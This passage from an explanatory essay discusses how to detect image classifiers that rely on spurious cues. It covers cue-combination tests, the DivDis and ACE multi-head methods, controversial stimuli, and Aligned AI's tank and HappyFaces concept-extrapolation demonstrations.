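| Cow, grass, clear | Cow | Cow | Cow |
| Cow, sand, cloudy | Cow | Camel | Cow |
| Cow, sand, clear | Cow | Camel | Camel |
| Camel, grass, cloudy | Camel | Cow | Cow |
| Camel, grass, clear | Camel | Cow | Camel |
| Camel, sand, cloudy | Camel | Camel | Camel |

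The majority rule is a realistic alternative to the animal rule, since a network that adds up evidence and gives the three cues equal weight would follow it. The two rules differ on only two of the six composites. Reviewers could check the other four, including a cow on sand and a camel on grass, and find every label correct, even though the network would call a cow on sand under a clear sky a camel.

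Checking all six composites would settle the question for these three cues. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies a related problem in systems that combine a network with logical rules. It proves that a learner needs at least log_r(k + 1) questions, each with r possible answers, to identify the right one of k + 1 candidates. The same counting applies here, so 64 rules and two possible labels require at least six checks. But the number of combinations doubles with each new cue. Four cues leave 14 combinations untested and 16,384 rules that fit the training pictures, and ten cues have 1,024 combinations.

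The reviewed images can't test the effect of a cue that is the same in all of them. If all eight pictures show animals in daylight, a network could label every one correctly and still rely on the ground rather than the animal in pictures taken at night.

Most of the 64 rules are arguably absurd. Some, for example, label a cow on grass "camel" because the sky is clear, but label a camel in the same place "cow". It seems reasonable to assume that replacing a camel cue with a cow cue never changes the answer from "cow" to "camel". Only 18 of the 64 rules meet this condition, and two images are then enough to confirm the animal rule. If the network labels the cow on sand under a clear sky "cow", it must also label the other cows "cow", since their ground, sky or both favour a cow. If it labels the camel on grass under a cloudy sky "camel", it must likewise label the other camels "camel". Without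 the assumption, 16 rules would still fit the answers to these two images.

So two images can replace six, but only with an assumption about the network that the images don't establish. Real networks can violate such assumptions. When Gupta and colleagues blended two pictures that each scored well for a class, the blend often scored much lower.

### Training rivals to disagree

Reviewers can pick the decisive images only if they know which rules to separate. Lee and colleagues' method, Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis), generates the rival rules automatically. It needs labelled training pictures and a second, unlabelled collection in which the cues don't always go together. One network has several output layers, called heads, and each head acts as a separate classifier. Training minimises

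Σ_i E(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i R(f_i),

where f_i is the rule of head i, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the second and third terms. E measures a head's errors on the labelled pictures, so every head has to fit them. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, i.e. how much one answer reveals about the other. R discourages a head from giving nearly all the unlabelled pictures the same label.

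For example, suppose the unlabelled pictures show each combination of animal and ground equally often. A head that follows the animal and a head that follows the ground then have a mutual information of 0. Two heads that always agree or always disagree have a mutual information of ln 2, or about 0.69, because each head's answer determines the other's. Lee and colleagues therefore don't simply reward disagreement, since a head that reverses another head's answers uses the same cue.

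A person then labels the few pictures on which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the head that labels the most of them correctly. Lee and colleagues also show that a person can sometimes choose the head from heatmaps. In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. Heatmaps for a single training image showed that one head used the digit and the other used the photograph. Inspection is much easier here than in an open-ended review, because the viewer only has to choose between two candidates and already knows which half of the image matters.

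Choosing the right images to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In one test, Lee and colleagues used pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, and removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training set. An ordinarily trained network was only 7.0% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4% with two heads and 16 labels. Training two networks separately and choosing between them in the same way gave 36.0%, so the labels alone don't explain the improvement. With only four labels, DivDis did better than two methods that used 128 labels for further training.

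Labels for random pictures are less efficient. Lee and colleagues prove that

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two heads, a difference of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, m is about 35. In the experiment with digits and vehicles, one well-chosen label was enough.

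DivDis did less well in harder cases. In a set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain to treat it, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. For patients without a drain, DivDis only slightly improved how well the network ranked sick patients above healthy ones, from 0.717 to 0.737 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

Another test used images made of four small pictures, any of which could predict the label in training. When DivDis used four heads, the best head for each cue was right 99.4% of the time for handwritten digits, 75.1% for house numbers, 66.1% for clothing and 53.4% for photographs of objects. Guessing would give 50%, and the upper bound for the photographs was 68.7%. DivDis would therefore have barely learned the intended concept if it had been the photographs.

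### Images on which two networks disagree

DivDis looks for disputed images in an existing collection, but researchers can also synthesise them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until two trained networks confidently give the image different labels. In its simplest form, the score they try to raise is

c(x) = min{ P_A(a | x), P_B(b | x) },

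where P_A(a | x) is the probability that network A gives to label a for image x, and P_B(b | x) is the probability that network B gives to a different label b. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.8. Since the two networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. Nobody needs to know the correct label while the computer is making the image, so people only have to judge the result.

Golan and colleagues compared nine networks that recognise handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. Pairs of networks trained only to assign labels often gave confident but different answers for images in which people saw no digit, so both networks were wrong. The system that best matched people's answers also models what images of each digit look like. But it predicted a person's answers less well than other people's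 answers did, and it did worse than some of the other networks on the ordinary digits. The comparison therefore showed that this system was the best of the nine, but did not verify it as a model of how people recognise digits.

Searching for images on which two networks disagree can't reveal a fault that both share. If both call a cow on sand "camel", the search will skip that image. This gap is serious because comparing several networks might never reveal that they all mistake bird feeders for hummingbirds.

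An experiment by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) suggests that reusing one network's difficult images to test another is also risky. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, they used four ImageNet networks with strong adversarial training. They adjusted an image generator's inputs to make 1,008 images, each labelled differently by two of the networks, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

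Each network agreed with people on 49% to 51% of its own images. One of the two networks matches a person's choice on every image, so the average over the four networks had to be about 50%. But one network could have matched people much better than the others, and none did. The majority choice of the other viewers predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time, so most of the images were not highly ambiguous.

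The same four networks agreed with people on 65% to 72% of the images made for other pairs. Reznik and colleagues conclude that testing a classifier only on images made for other models may miss some of its faults. Reviewers who use a standard set of composites for every network run the same risk.

Later studies have also used images for which models' predictions differ. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compares six models of how similar faces look to people. It uses sets of faces for which the models make different predictions, so that people's judgments can help decide between them. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses differences between networks' predictions to make images of digits for studying how people's perceptions vary. Such images may therefore also divide the reviewers, who would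 then have no agreed label for choosing between the rules.

### The tank detector

Aligned AI, an AI safety company, uses the term concept extrapolation for extending a concept beyond the setting in which it was defined. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. People could once define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain came with it. Medicine then made it possible for these features to occur separately, and people had to decide which of them should define death.

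The company's best-known demonstration is based on an old story in which the Pentagon trains a network to find tanks hidden among trees, but the network learns to recognise the weather instead. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* calls the story apocryphal. The tanks appear on sunny days in the paper's own summary, but on cloudy days in the 1998 account by Neil Fraser that it quotes.

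Aligned AI recreated the fault by training a CLIP-based classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests without tanks on dark days. The classifier separated the displayed training pictures perfectly. The company also ranked 30 random pictures from a less biased collection by the classifier's confidence that they showed a tank. More of the pictures at the "tank" end lacked a tank than contained one.

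The company's algorithm then used the unlabelled pictures to produce another classifier that also fitted the labels. According to the post, the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show a viewer that the original responded to brightness and the new one to tanks. The post also reports that the new classifier labelled the unlabelled pictures correctly, but it doesn't give an accuracy figure, the size of the datasets or a description of the algorithm. A reader who asked for technical details was told they would be in a forthcoming paper.

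Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* provides figures for a similar task. The benchmark, HappyFaces, contains photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and other faces the word "SAD". In some unlabelled pictures, the word and the expression conflict, and the share of such pictures is called the mix rate. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the words and another for the expressions.

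Aligned AI reports a performance of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, and a normalised average of 0.903 over mix rates from 0% to 30%. Mostly random behaviour can reach 0.75, so only scores above that are informative. This announcement also leaves out the method, describing it as "to be published". Stuart Armstrong, who works at the company, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* that they were still getting around to writing it up. The 2023 introduction by Franklin and colleagues doesn't give an algorithm either.

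Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues later published an algorithm, which they label "patent pending", in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). It is unclear whether Aligned AI used this algorithm on the tanks. Like DivDis, the algorithm trains several heads on the same labelled pictures. It then finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads are already most likely to disagree, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those pictures only.

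The user must set a minimum mix rate, which determines how many pictures the heads should disagree on. Daniels and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of images and text. With a minimum of 10%, it did better than its competitors when the true mix rate was 10%, but worse as disputed examples became more common. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above, and poorly below that. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50%. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) had also found that such methods are highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data.

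Daniels and colleagues say that users can estimate the mix rate without labels. Their comparison also used the correct test labels to match each head with a concept, so it measured how well the methods generate the right candidates, but not whether people would choose correctly between them.

### Rivals that nobody generated

The case for these methods is that labelling a few well-chosen images can settle a lot. One image was enough for the digits and vehicles, and two for the tanks. People are also good at the reviewers' task, which is to label ordinary pictures rather than interpret synthesised images or guess what a unit responds to. The approach can also help test an existing classifier, because the pictures on which the generated rules disagree are good test cases.

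But correct answers on these pictures rule out only the rules that somebody generated. In the interview, Armstrong gives the example of images that show the same digit twice, one above the other. Each curve of each digit predicts the label, so there are hundreds of possible cues, although people see only two, the upper digit and the lower one. According to Armstrong, the unlabelled pictures determine which of these cues the method can separate. If every unlabelled picture of a bird feeder also shows a hummingbird, nothing leads the method to produce separate heads for the bird and the feeder.

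Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, raised a more general form of this objection. Anyone can invent a rule that matches the intended one until some arbitrary point and then reverses. A classifier, for example, could follow the animal until a certain date and the ground afterwards. Armstrong replied that we should ignore rules that flip for no reason unless there is some evidence for them, as we do in other empirical questions. He also said that there is a huge and growing number of possible extrapolations, but not of useful and acceptable ones.

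This is a good reply to the objection based on invented rules, because without some assumption of this kind, no set of observations would support any prediction. But it doesn't remove the problem for image classifiers, because the spurious features researchers have found in them are not arbitrary like the invented rules. Bird feeders, eucalyptus leaves and chest drains are ordinary things that are correlated with the label in photographs. A method could fail to generate the corresponding rules simply because it has too few heads or the wrong unlabelled pictures.

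The approach also relies on being able to show people the disputed cases. With an image classifier, someone can print two pictures and ask which one contains a tank. It is much less clear what to show people when the AI system is more general and the disputed concept is abstract, such as human flourishing.

Finally, agreement that reviewers find for one network may not hold after the network is repaired. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) cites work by Li and colleagues, who studied training data with two spurious features per class and found that methods that reduced a network's reliance on one feature increased its reliance on the other. A cow classifier retrained to ignore the grass may rely more on the sky, so reviewers would have to repeat even the tests that the old version passed.
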